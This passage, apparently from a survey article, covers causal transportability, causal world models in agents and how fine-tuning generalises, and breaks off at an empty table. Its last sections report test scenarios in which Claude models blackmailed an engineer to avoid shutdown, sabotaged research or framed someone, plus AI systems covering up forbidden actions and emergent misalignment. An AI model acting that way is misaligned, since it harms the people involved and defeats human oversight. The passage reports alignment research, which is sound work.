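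Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that decides such questions for any selection diagram. It breaks the target effect into parts and tries to obtain each one from source experiments or target observations. They prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. When it fails, it returns the part of the graph that caused the failure.

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) states the same criterion using the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. An effect is transportable exactly when the rules can rewrite P(y | do(x), s) so that do and S never appear in the same term. Source experiments then supply the terms with do, and observations of the target supply the terms with S.

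Once a designer has drawn the diagram, a computer can check whether transfer is derivable before anyone collects data. A "yes" is reliable only if the diagram is correct. A "no" means that at least two models fit the diagram and all the data but imply different results for the target. A better algorithm can't fix this, but a further assumption might, such as that the effects are linear.

A "no" also doesn't mean that an agent will fail. The button may work the same way on both sites. A language model is trained on text about many websites, so it may guess correctly where the diagram and the source data don't determine the answer.

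### Bounds in place of an answer

Data that leave several answers open may still rule out others. Suppose the designer is sure that the action works equally well on old layouts on both sites, but knows nothing about new layouts on the target. (A selection diagram can express this only if success on old pages and success on new pages are separate variables, since S marks whole mechanisms.) The action then succeeds on between 27% (0.3 × 0.9) and 97% of target pages. The designer can prefer it to an alternative that succeeds 20% of the time, but can't tell whether it is better than the search box.

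*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general method for finding such bounds. If X and Y each have two values, there are four functions from X to Y: always 0, always 1, the same as X, and the opposite of X. Any model of X and Y, however complicated, is equivalent to one that picks among these functions at random, with probabilities that may depend on X's noise. Two settings that share a mechanism must use the same probabilities for it. A computer then searches for the model that fits all the source data and has the worst result in the target. That result is a tight bound, because a model that fits the source data and the shared mechanisms reaches it.

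In one example, the target shares the mechanism of Y with one source and the mechanism of X with another. A prediction rule that is wrong about 10% of the time in the first source and 6% in the second is wrong at most 18% of the time in the target.

For images, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the lists of functions with neural networks, which share weights wherever settings share a mechanism. They trained classifiers to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The digit's colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed the colour mechanism to change in the target. In the worst case, an ordinary classifier was wrong on about 95% of target images because it relied on colour. A classifier trained repeatedly against its own worst cases had a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge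 that the comparison is unequal, since only the second classifier had the diagram.

### Familiar steps in a new arrangement

The new task may also combine familiar steps in a different way, and an ordinary selection diagram can't represent this because both settings must have the same arrows. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, extend the theory to such cases. In their first example, the data are digits, and apart from occasional errors the last digit is

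Y = X₁ − X₂ (mod 10) in the source

Y = X₃ − X₂ (mod 10) in the target

Subtraction carries over from the source task to the target, but no rule for predicting Y directly from some of the other digits does. A learner that knows which digits to subtract can learn the operation from source data alone.

For longer sequences, they assume a discrepancy oracle, a table that gives 0 if target position i and source position j have the same mechanism and 1 if they don't. With the oracle and both causal graphs, a learner knows which data to pool. Let N be the number of source sequences and n the much smaller number of target sequences. If m of the positions to be predicted have a match in the source and u have none, the error above the minimum possible is at most of order

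C · ( m / (ε² · N) + u / (ε · n) )

Here ε is a lower limit on the probability of any combination of symbols, and C is the number of symbols raised to the power c + 1, where c is the largest number of direct causes any position has. With ten digits and two causes, C is 1,000. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two causes, it would be 10¹⁵, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for text. A single unmatched position can dominate the error, because the learner must learn it from the n target sequences alone.

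If no oracle is available, a learner can build a predictor for every possible oracle and pair of graphs, then keep the one that does best on held-out target data. This adds an error of order √(T³ · log T / n), where T is the number of positions in the target and n is the number of held-out target examples. If we ignore constants and the logarithm, a target with 10 positions needs thousands of examples, and one with 100 positions needs millions.

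The experiments went much better than these worst-case figures. In one, the source contained simple operations such as maximum, minimum and remainder, and the target combined them into Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The search without an oracle needed about 20 target examples to match a learner with the true oracle. With 1,000 examples it was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a learner that used only target data. In another, the target's last step was a multiplication that the source lacked. Source data then gave no advantage, and pooling all the data made the predictions worse.

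Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also corrupted the oracle by flipping some of its entries. The learner that relied on the oracle got worse as they flipped more entries, and eventually did worse than a learner that pooled all the data indiscriminately.

A May 2025 version of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's paper mentions fine-tuning language models for reasoning as an example of this kind of problem. The experiments in both versions use only sequences of digits. The later version explains that no one has the causal graphs or a meaningful oracle for tests in natural language. The theory also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that every combination of symbols is possible, but grammar rules out some combinations in text.

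### Who could supply the oracle?

If a coding agent's two projects use the same version of a library, they share its code exactly, and a program can check this from the files. The oracle also requires the noise to have the same distribution, which may not hold if the projects have different settings or users. A web agent has less evidence because it sees pages and not the code that produces them. Two shops built on the same commercial platform probably share a checkout process, but the agent's developer may have to guess whether they do.

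People who write planning problems specify by hand what carries over from one problem to another. Geffner (2021), in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, describes how they divide a problem into a domain and an instance. The domain contains the rules that hold in every problem, and these rules carry over. In a delivery task, for example, one rule is that a robot can pick up an object if its hand is empty and the object is in the same cell. The instance lists the objects, their locations and their destinations. Nobody has written a domain for the open web. Geffner proposes learning such rules from data.

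Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that a language model could propose the graphs and the oracle, though they haven't tested this. The model's proposals would contain errors, so someone would have to check them against the target.

Checking which of several predictors will carry over to a target task takes more data from that task when their errors on it are closer together. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for linear prediction. If the best predictor's target error is lower than the others' by Δ, a designer with plenty of source data needs on the order of 1/Δ labelled target examples to find it. With far fewer, no algorithm can find it reliably.

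Suppose the action on the shopping sites succeeds on new layouts either 40% of the time, as on the source site, or 80%. Ten trials would usually be enough to tell which. The chance of seven or more successes is 88% if the rate is 80%, and about 5% if it is 40%. Such trials are easy to run when the agent is looking for a receipt, but expensive when it is placing orders.

### The demonstration graph as a selection diagram

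In the *DICE* graph, what transfers is a node. In a selection diagram, the demonstrated task and the new task are two settings of one graph, and what transfers is a mechanism with no S arrow. For the shopping sites, the diagram is

S₁ → Z → Y ← X ← S₂, with a further arrow Z → X

The arrow from S₂ to X represents a difference in who chooses the action: a demonstrator in one setting and the agent in the other. This difference does not prevent knowledge from carrying over, because do(x) removes every arrow into X. An incidental detail, such as the shop's name, is a variable that may differ between the tasks but does not affect success.

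To predict from demonstrations how well an action will work in the new task, a designer would have to assert all of the following:

| Assertion | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The two tasks have the same variables and arrows | The new site requires a login first |
| On a given layout, the action is equally likely to succeed in both tasks | The same button opens a different menu |
| The demonstrator had no hidden information that affected both the choice of action and the result | The demonstrator knew which orders had receipts |
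| The action doesn't change the layout | Clicking the button loads the mobile version of the page |
| The demonstrations cover every layout in the new task | The new site has a third layout |
| The demonstrations include failures in their true proportion | The developer kept only successful runs |

The last claim is false for *DICE*, which keeps only successes in its pool. Any success rate calculated from that pool is 100%, whatever the action or layout, so we can't tell from the records whether the menu or the search box works better.

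Even if all six assertions hold, the formula only describes what someone could calculate from the records. A language model that reads two of those records may still click "Orders" on a new layout because both demonstrators clicked it.

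## Does doing well on new tasks require having learned the causal structure?

Many agents do well on new tasks without being given a causal graph. They may have learned the causal structure themselves, or they may be succeeding without it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that if an agent does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model. No benchmark tests a set that large, and an agent can succeed under the smaller sets researchers test with much less than an approximate causal model.

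### One decision under every shift

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision D to maximise a utility U, a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent observes some of the environment's variables and follows a policy, a rule that gives a decision for each possible observation. Its regret is how far its average utility falls below the best possible average.

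A shift is an intervention on the environment. It may fix a variable at one value, or change every value by a rule, such as moving all the objects in an image to the left. It may also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another the rest of the time. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under it.

If the agent has no regret under any such shift, its policies determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model. This model may miss weak arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret.

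They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, and the doctor has to judge each patient's risk without trial and error. To do this after any such move, the doctor would have to know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

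The proof shows how to calculate the causal model from the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose an agent is looking for a receipt on a shopping site. The menu works only on pages with the old layout, and the search box works only on pages with the new one. The agent must choose between the menu and the search box before it sees the page. In the desktop version, 70% of pages have the old layout, and in the mobile version, 10% do. We don't know these figures, but we can ask the agent what it would do under any shift.

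Under a shift that puts every user on the desktop version, the agent chooses the menu. This reveals only that at least half of desktop pages have the old layout. To find out more, we mix this shift with another that gives every page the new layout. The desktop shift happens with probability q and the new-layout shift happens otherwise. If p is the share of desktop pages with the old layout, the menu succeeds with probability p · q and the search box with probability 1 − p · q. A perfect agent switches between them where the two are equal:

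q = 1 / (2p)

If the agent switches at q = 5/7, p is 0.7. The same method works for the mobile version when it is mixed with a shift that gives every page the old layout. There the agent switches at q = 5/9, so 90% of mobile pages have the new layout.

Setting the version therefore changes the layout, so the version is a cause of the layout. If the two only had a common cause, the agent's choices would imply the same share of old layouts for both versions. For longer chains of causes, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to their causes, one variable at a time.

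The probabilities in this example come from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). The paper gives the utility as "D AND Y", but under that rule one decision would never be worse than the other, so the agent would have no reason to switch. The paper's calculation gives the right answer because it uses a utility of 1 when the decision matches the layout, as this example does.

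An imperfect agent's choices show less about p. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, which puts p between 0.64 and 0.78. If 65% of mobile pages had the old layout instead of 10%, this agent's choices might not show that the version affects the layout.

### What success on a benchmark reveals

A benchmark tests a finite number of tasks, and each one narrows down the causal model only a little. If an agent chooses correctly on the desktop mixture at q = 0.6 and q = 0.8, we can conclude only that p is between 0.63 and 0.83. If the benchmark contains only ordinary desktop pages, an agent that always uses the menu does as well as possible without knowing anything about what determines the layout.

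The tasks in a typical benchmark also don't change most of the environment's mechanisms. In ALFWorld, a household text game, objects move between tasks, but fridges always cool things. An agent that has memorised "to cool something, put it in the fridge" passes as easily as one that knows why this works. Only a test that changed the mechanism, such as one with a broken fridge, would distinguish them. The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable that matters, including those the agent never observes.

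Richens and Everitt prove that the agent has "learned" the causal model in the sense that someone who knows the utility function, and can ask the agent what it would do under every shift, could calculate the model from its answers. They don't prove that the agent contains a separate component that represents the graph, since an agent that only stored a complete list of the right decisions would also satisfy the theorem.

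The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, because otherwise the agent could always do the same thing. It has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average, which the agent can ignore. The most restrictive condition for a language-model agent is that its decision must not change any part of the environment that affects the utility. Classifying an image meets this condition, but taking a sheet of paper from a table does not.

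The theorem holds however the agent arrives at its policies, even if it learns from data collected after the shift. Richens and Everitt therefore conclude that no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under every shift if the training data and the data from the new setting together don't determine the direction of an important arrow in the causal graph. An algorithm may still do well under the shifts that actually occur.

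### Agents that change their environment

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the condition that decisions must not affect the environment. Suppose clicking the menu sometimes loads the mobile version of the site, so the agent's choice influences the layout. The switching argument still works because a shift that fixes the version overrides the effect of the click.

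The algorithm in their earlier paper recovers the mechanisms of all variables except those that the decision affects directly. It must be given a list of those exceptions, and it requires an agent that makes the best decision under every shift. In the shopping example, it would reveal how the version affects the layout but not how often a click changes the version, which the agent needs to know.

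Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different approach. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as opening the account page and then the list of orders, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

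√( 2P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on the agent's choices. Suppose an agent's first action commits it to one of two ways of meeting its goal: a button works more than six times in ten clicks, or it works six times or fewer. The agent's choice shows which outcome it considers more likely. Repeating this with different thresholds gives an estimate of how often the button works.

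With δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 subgoals, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a 1% probability, the estimate is off by at most 1.5 points, so an agent this good may have ignored the event completely. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. It can know which button is most likely to work without knowing how likely that is.

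Their model shows how each action affects the state as a whole, but not which variables within the state affect which others, so it is not a causal graph. The proof assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. An agent that places orders it can't cancel doesn't meet the last condition.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

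Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model that only imitates recordings can learn a method for discovering causal structure. It can then use the method in a new environment, as long as it can act there. Without such a method, a model that only imitates recordings seems unable to achieve low regret under every shift, because no set of recordings can cover every causal structure.

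In their simplest experiment, a causal graph linked five variables, A to E, and changed in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to set. The researchers trained a model to imitate the expert's actions on graphs where D never affected E, even indirectly. They tested it on graphs where E depended most strongly on D or on a path through D.

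The model experimented, discovered the link from D to E and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four shortcuts, which included repeating the experiment that had given the highest value and relying on correlations. In a follow-up, watching the variables at test time was not enough, and the model had to intervene on them. In another experiment, where five of ten variables mattered, it learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

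The graph was different in every recording, so the links in any one graph didn't carry over. The transferable knowledge was the procedure "set each variable and see what changes". The recordings also avoided the problem of the expert who already knows which box holds the prize. This expert started each episode without knowing the graph, so everything it learned was visible in the recording.

The method depends on recordings that contain experiments. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who reads the paper instead of running the study. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), the stronger the interventions during the demonstrations, the better the models recovered the causal mechanisms and the more accurate they were under new conditions.

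Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each episode, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The model could change an object to make it unique in one feature, then pick it up to see whether that feature was the right one. In the prompt's four worked examples, the right feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla also succeeded when the third feature was the right one if the examples included explanations and written reasoning, but not without them.

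This test favoured the model because the researchers had selected examples that worked well on new problems with the two familiar features. But a related experiment also suggests that explanations matter. The researchers trained agents on scenes where the rewarded object was unique in all of colour, shape and texture, so the scenes alone could not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by whichever feature the explanations described.

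These environments are much simpler than a website. The causal graphs had a handful of variables and no loops, and the agent in the first experiment had a separate input and a separate action for each variable. An agent on a new website first has to work out what the variables are.

### Seven levers and a door

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use a causal structure when they have complete solutions from another environment that shares it. The test was a game with seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player pushes two levers and then tries the door. The player has 30 attempts to find all three solutions.

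The game comes in two forms. In the common-cause form, one lever unlocks three others, and any of those three then opens the door. In the common-effect form, any of three levers unlocks a fourth, which opens the door. The remaining levers do nothing. The researchers first ran each model about 30 times on each form with no examples, describing the levers in text. They compared the results with those of 80 people in an earlier study:

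| Player | Common cause: found all three | Average attempts | Common effect: found all three | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 19.4 | 65% | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 11.8 | 67% | 19.7 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 68% | 16.9 | 87% | 14.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 8.1 | 100% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 18.6 | 86% | 20.1 |

The models did at least as well as people. People did about equally well on the common-cause and common-effect forms, but GPT-5.2 did much better on the common-cause form, and Claude succeeded more often on the common-effect form. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on biases from their training data that favour one direction of reasoning.

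They then put all three solutions from a previous environment in the prompt. The new environment had the same causal structure, but the levers were in different places and could have different colours. With both forms combined, the average number of attempts changed as follows:

| Player | Without earlier solutions | With earlier solutions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
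| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −11% |

Only people and Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount, and they improved at different stages. People with experience found their first solution after 5.0 attempts on average, compared with 9.0 without it. None of the models found its first solution significantly faster with the examples, but Gemini then needed only 1.1 further attempts to find its second, compared with 3.3 without them. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can apply a known structure only after they have found one solution in the new environment, and that this is a qualitative difference from people.

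The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for Gemini than for the others. Without any examples, Gemini found its first solution after 4.8 attempts, slightly fewer than people with experience needed, so it had less room to improve. The comparison with people is also uneven because people had played earlier rounds themselves, while the models only read a list of solutions. Some of people's improvement may have come from getting used to the game.

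The study also lacks a condition in which the earlier solutions come from the other form of the game. If those helped Gemini just as much, the improvement would come from seeing what a solution looks like rather than from the causal structure. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

### When symptoms predict better than causes

The theorem applies to prediction too, since a prediction is a decision that doesn't affect what it predicts. A model that predicts well under every shift must therefore have learned the causal structure. Many people infer from such theory that models should rely on the causes of whatever they predict, because causal mechanisms tend to stay the same across settings.

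Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular prediction tasks, such as predicting a person's income or whether a patient will die in hospital. In one task, models trained on data from some racial groups predicted diabetes in others. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by their causal relation to the target. Education and past smoking are causes of diabetes. Obesity is arguably a cause, but it can also result from treatment. High blood pressure is an effect.

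In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in the new domain, within statistical error, and models that used only clear causes did worse. In most tasks, the accuracy of the models with every feature also fell no more than that of the other models between the old domain and the new one. In the five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the target, adding these features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. Algorithms designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary ones trained on the features that were at least arguably causes.

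This is partly because the clear causes contained little information. Nastl and Hardt counted 5 of 7,491 features as clear causes of death in hospital. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models restricted to causes did little more than predict the most common answer every time. But the broader sets of arguable causes, which were far larger, didn't beat the full set of features either.

Theory guarantees that a model built on all the direct causes has the best worst-case performance when the other features can change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute this, but they argue that real tabular datasets rarely meet the theory's assumptions. They also suggest why using all the available features might work. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other.

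Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the tasks hardly tested the theory. They examined three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly. Many features labelled as causes had a relationship with the target that changed a lot between domains, which should not happen if the labels are right and there is no hidden common cause. Many non-causal features had a stable relationship with the target, so models that used them had an advantage.

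They illustrated this with a simulation in which the target y depends on a causal feature x and a group of other features r:

y = a · x + s · (b · r) + noise

In training, s is 1. A model that uses both x and r does best if s stays at 1, but a model that uses only x does better if s becomes −1. Suppose x and r are independent, and b · r and the noise each have variance 1. The model that uses only x then has an average squared error of 2 for either value of s. The model that uses both has an average squared error of 1 if s stays at 1 and 5 if s becomes −1.

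Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but their equation computes y from r, so r could just as well be a set of causes whose effects on y reverse. The simulation therefore shows that using stable features helps, whether or not they are causes, which is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results. Both groups conclude that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these tasks, and they disagree mainly about whether the method or the test is at fault.

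### How large the shift must be

Kostin and colleagues work out when causal knowledge pays off in an example based on skin cancer. The disease has two causes and two symptoms. In the new population, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by an amount t, while the other symptom's mechanism stays the same. The noise terms all have a variance of 1. With unlimited data from the old population, the average squared errors in the new one are:

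| Shift t | Both causes only | Causes and the stable symptom | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The model with all four features performs best until t reaches about 1.2, even though one of its features is unreliable. Beyond that, the best model keeps the stable symptom and drops the one that shifted. A model that uses only the causes is never the best here, although it limits the damage from a large shift.

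Someone who knows the causal graph but not the size of the shift needs labelled examples from the new population to choose between the last two columns. This takes on the order of 1/Δ examples, where Δ is the difference between the two errors, and no algorithm can do it reliably with far fewer. At t = 1, Δ is 0.06, which means roughly 18 examples, ignoring constants. At t = 3, Δ is 0.83, and one or two examples may be enough.

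Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large enough to detect from the few examples available. When the two errors are too close to tell apart, a wrong choice does little harm because it adds only about Δ to the error.

Comparing old settings with one another cannot safely replace examples from the new one. Suppose the old data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause. A standard method finds every set of features whose predictions are stable across both populations, then keeps only the features that appear in all of those sets. Here, it keeps only the first cause. But the second cause shifts in the new population, so the error of a model that uses only the first cause grows without limit as t increases.

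### From tables to agents

Nobody in these prediction tasks acts on the result. High blood pressure helps to predict diabetes, but lowering it would not cure the disease. An agent has to recognise its situation and then choose what to do, and the tabular results mainly concern the first step. To guess a page's layout, an agent can use any clue, including a banner that has no effect on the layout, and discarding that clue because it isn't a cause would probably make the guess worse. To choose between the menu and the search box, the agent also needs to know how well each works on a given layout, which a correlation in the recordings may not reveal.

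An agent's own actions can also change how useful its clues are, as with the brake light that became useless once the model was driving. In the tabular tasks, the shift came from outside, for instance from a different group of patients, and the model's predictions did not affect it. Results from such tasks are therefore a poor guide to clues that the agent affects.

The shifts between agent tasks may also be larger. When the new task is about a different company from the one in the demonstration, every name changes at once, so a rule tied to one of those names will probably fail. But the layout of a search page may hardly change, and a rule based on it may still work even though nobody knows why. Kostin and colleagues prove their results only for linear prediction, but a developer can use the same approach by trying several versions of an agent on a few tasks from the new site.

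## What changes when the demonstrations are used to train the model?

A demonstration in a prompt affects only the task at hand, but fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can affect everything the model does afterwards. The model may learn to behave well only in situations like the training examples, or the training may also change behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change. In one well-known case, models trained to write insecure code began to promote anti-human views.

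### A graph for fine-tuning

Suppose a developer wants an agent to be honest about its failures. The training data are 1,000 records in which a search returns "Could not find" and the agent says that it doesn't know the answer. Let V be the trait the developer wants to teach, C the context the records come from, and D the records. Let W₀ be the model's weights before fine-tuning and W its weights afterwards, and let A be the agent's action in a new situation X. The graph is

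V → D → W → A, with further arrows C → D, W₀ → W and X → A

The trait and the context both cause the records, much as TK and ε_D do in the *DICE* graph. The trait can affect the new action only through the weights, so any effect it has depends on how training changes them.

Two different sets of weights would fit these records perfectly. One makes the agent admit every kind of failure, while the other only makes it write "I don't know" after the words "Could not find". If the agent later writes a program that fails its tests, the first set leads it to report the failure, but the second may leave it claiming that the program works.

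Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which here is

L(W) = − Σ log P_W(recorded action | recorded situation)

Every recorded situation contains a failed search, so the loss doesn't depend on what the agent does after a failed test. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Both explanations give each record the same probability, so even an ideal Bayesian reader would end with the odds it started with:

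P(trait | D) / P(habit | D) = P(trait) / P(habit)

The graph doesn't determine whether the model learns the trait or the habit, because the arrows are the same whichever weights training produces. Records from other contexts would help, because a habit tied to the words "Could not find" predicts the wrong action after a failed test.

### Actions and reasons

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of their training in good behaviour had used ordinary chats without agent tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this training did not cover agents well enough. They think that in unfamiliar scenes the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also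 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on the name.

They first tried training on scenarios like those in the test. Each scenario gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and they kept only the transcripts in which the assistant didn't act unethically. Next, they gave the model an extra instruction to think carefully about honesty and rules when writing its responses, then removed that instruction before training. In these responses, the assistant still made the right choice but also discussed its values.

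In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant goes through the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

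| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with discussion of values | 29 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, which looks for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. These two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

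The improvement also depended on the last step in building the dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, training on advice about the same subject gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Kutasov and colleagues describe this rewriting for the advice but not for the dilemmas, so the two datasets may differ in the quality of their answers as well as in who faces the dilemma. Rewriting the answers in both datasets the same way would separate the two effects.

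Their explanation is that reasons carry over better than actions, which is plausible given the causal graph. A record that shows only a refusal fits a narrow habit and a general trait equally well, but a model that learns to produce the reasoning behind the refusal can also use that reasoning in other situations. It could still learn to recite the reasoning only in familiar situations.

### Documents and stories

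Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that doesn't demonstrate a task. Before any chat training, they trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories have to show psychologically healthy characters, as theirs did, or whether any story about a kind AI would work.

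Training on documents taught the model the constitution's contents better than training on chats with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when the assistant describes its values in a chat, a model could learn either that the description is true or that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about this topic, since the chat fits both explanations.

Even training on the documents did not fully connect the constitution to the model's own conduct. Trained models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently. A model can learn a fact about a character called Claude without applying it to itself.

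The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses. That stage also worked better in more varied contexts. Kutasov and colleagues took chats with harmful requests and added longer system prompts (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. With the user's requests unchanged, the model improved faster on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing. In the graph, these additions change C but not the lesson, so a habit tied to plain chats becomes less useful for earning the reward.

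Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), the head of a different effort at the same company, was less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

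The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on particular datasets carried over to particular tests, mostly in older and smaller models. Lindsey gives a general judgment about alignment training rather than the result of one experiment. Passing a blackmail test is weak evidence of what a model will do when it has the chance to break into a server. Kutasov and colleagues likewise note that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their tests does not rule out harmful actions in other situations.

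### When a narrow lesson spreads

Developers sometimes want a lesson to stay narrow. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Learning only to write insecure code would have fit the training data, but the models learned something much broader.

The flaws seem to be responsible, since similar code without them had no such effect. Their apparent purpose matters too, because the broad misalignment was weaker when the request gave an educational reason for the insecure code.

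Training can cause misalignment even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues propose that the model perceives malign intent in the answers and moves away from its usual helpful character. But liking bad recorder music isn't an obvious sign of malice. The model might instead learn to say things an ordinary assistant wouldn't, including hostile things.

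A narrow solution may also be hard to find through training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to try to reach different solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general and fitted the training data equally well. They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal states in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test questions. A change that makes flawed code more likely may therefore also alter the answers to those questions.

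### An instruction that accounts for the behaviour

Tan and colleagues found that a simple method, which they call inoculation prompting, limits this spread. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when the model is in use.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally it would pick up both traits and show them in other conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned Spanish without the capitals. But the instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

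The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, unpopular tastes or ways to cheat at tasks ended up much less misaligned when the training data included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, even when the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction described broad malice, not the specific task.

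They explain the effect as "explaining away", which is the collider at work again. A trait and an instruction are both possible causes of a response, so evidence for the instruction weakens the evidence for the trait. Suppose a reader believes that a tenth of programmers are malicious, and that these write insecure code 90% of the time whatever anyone tells them. Other programmers do so 10% of the time, but 30% of the time after a weak hint and 90% after a clear instruction. The reader then sees insecure programs by one programmer:

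| Instruction to the programmer | Probability of malice after one program | After two |
|---|---|---|
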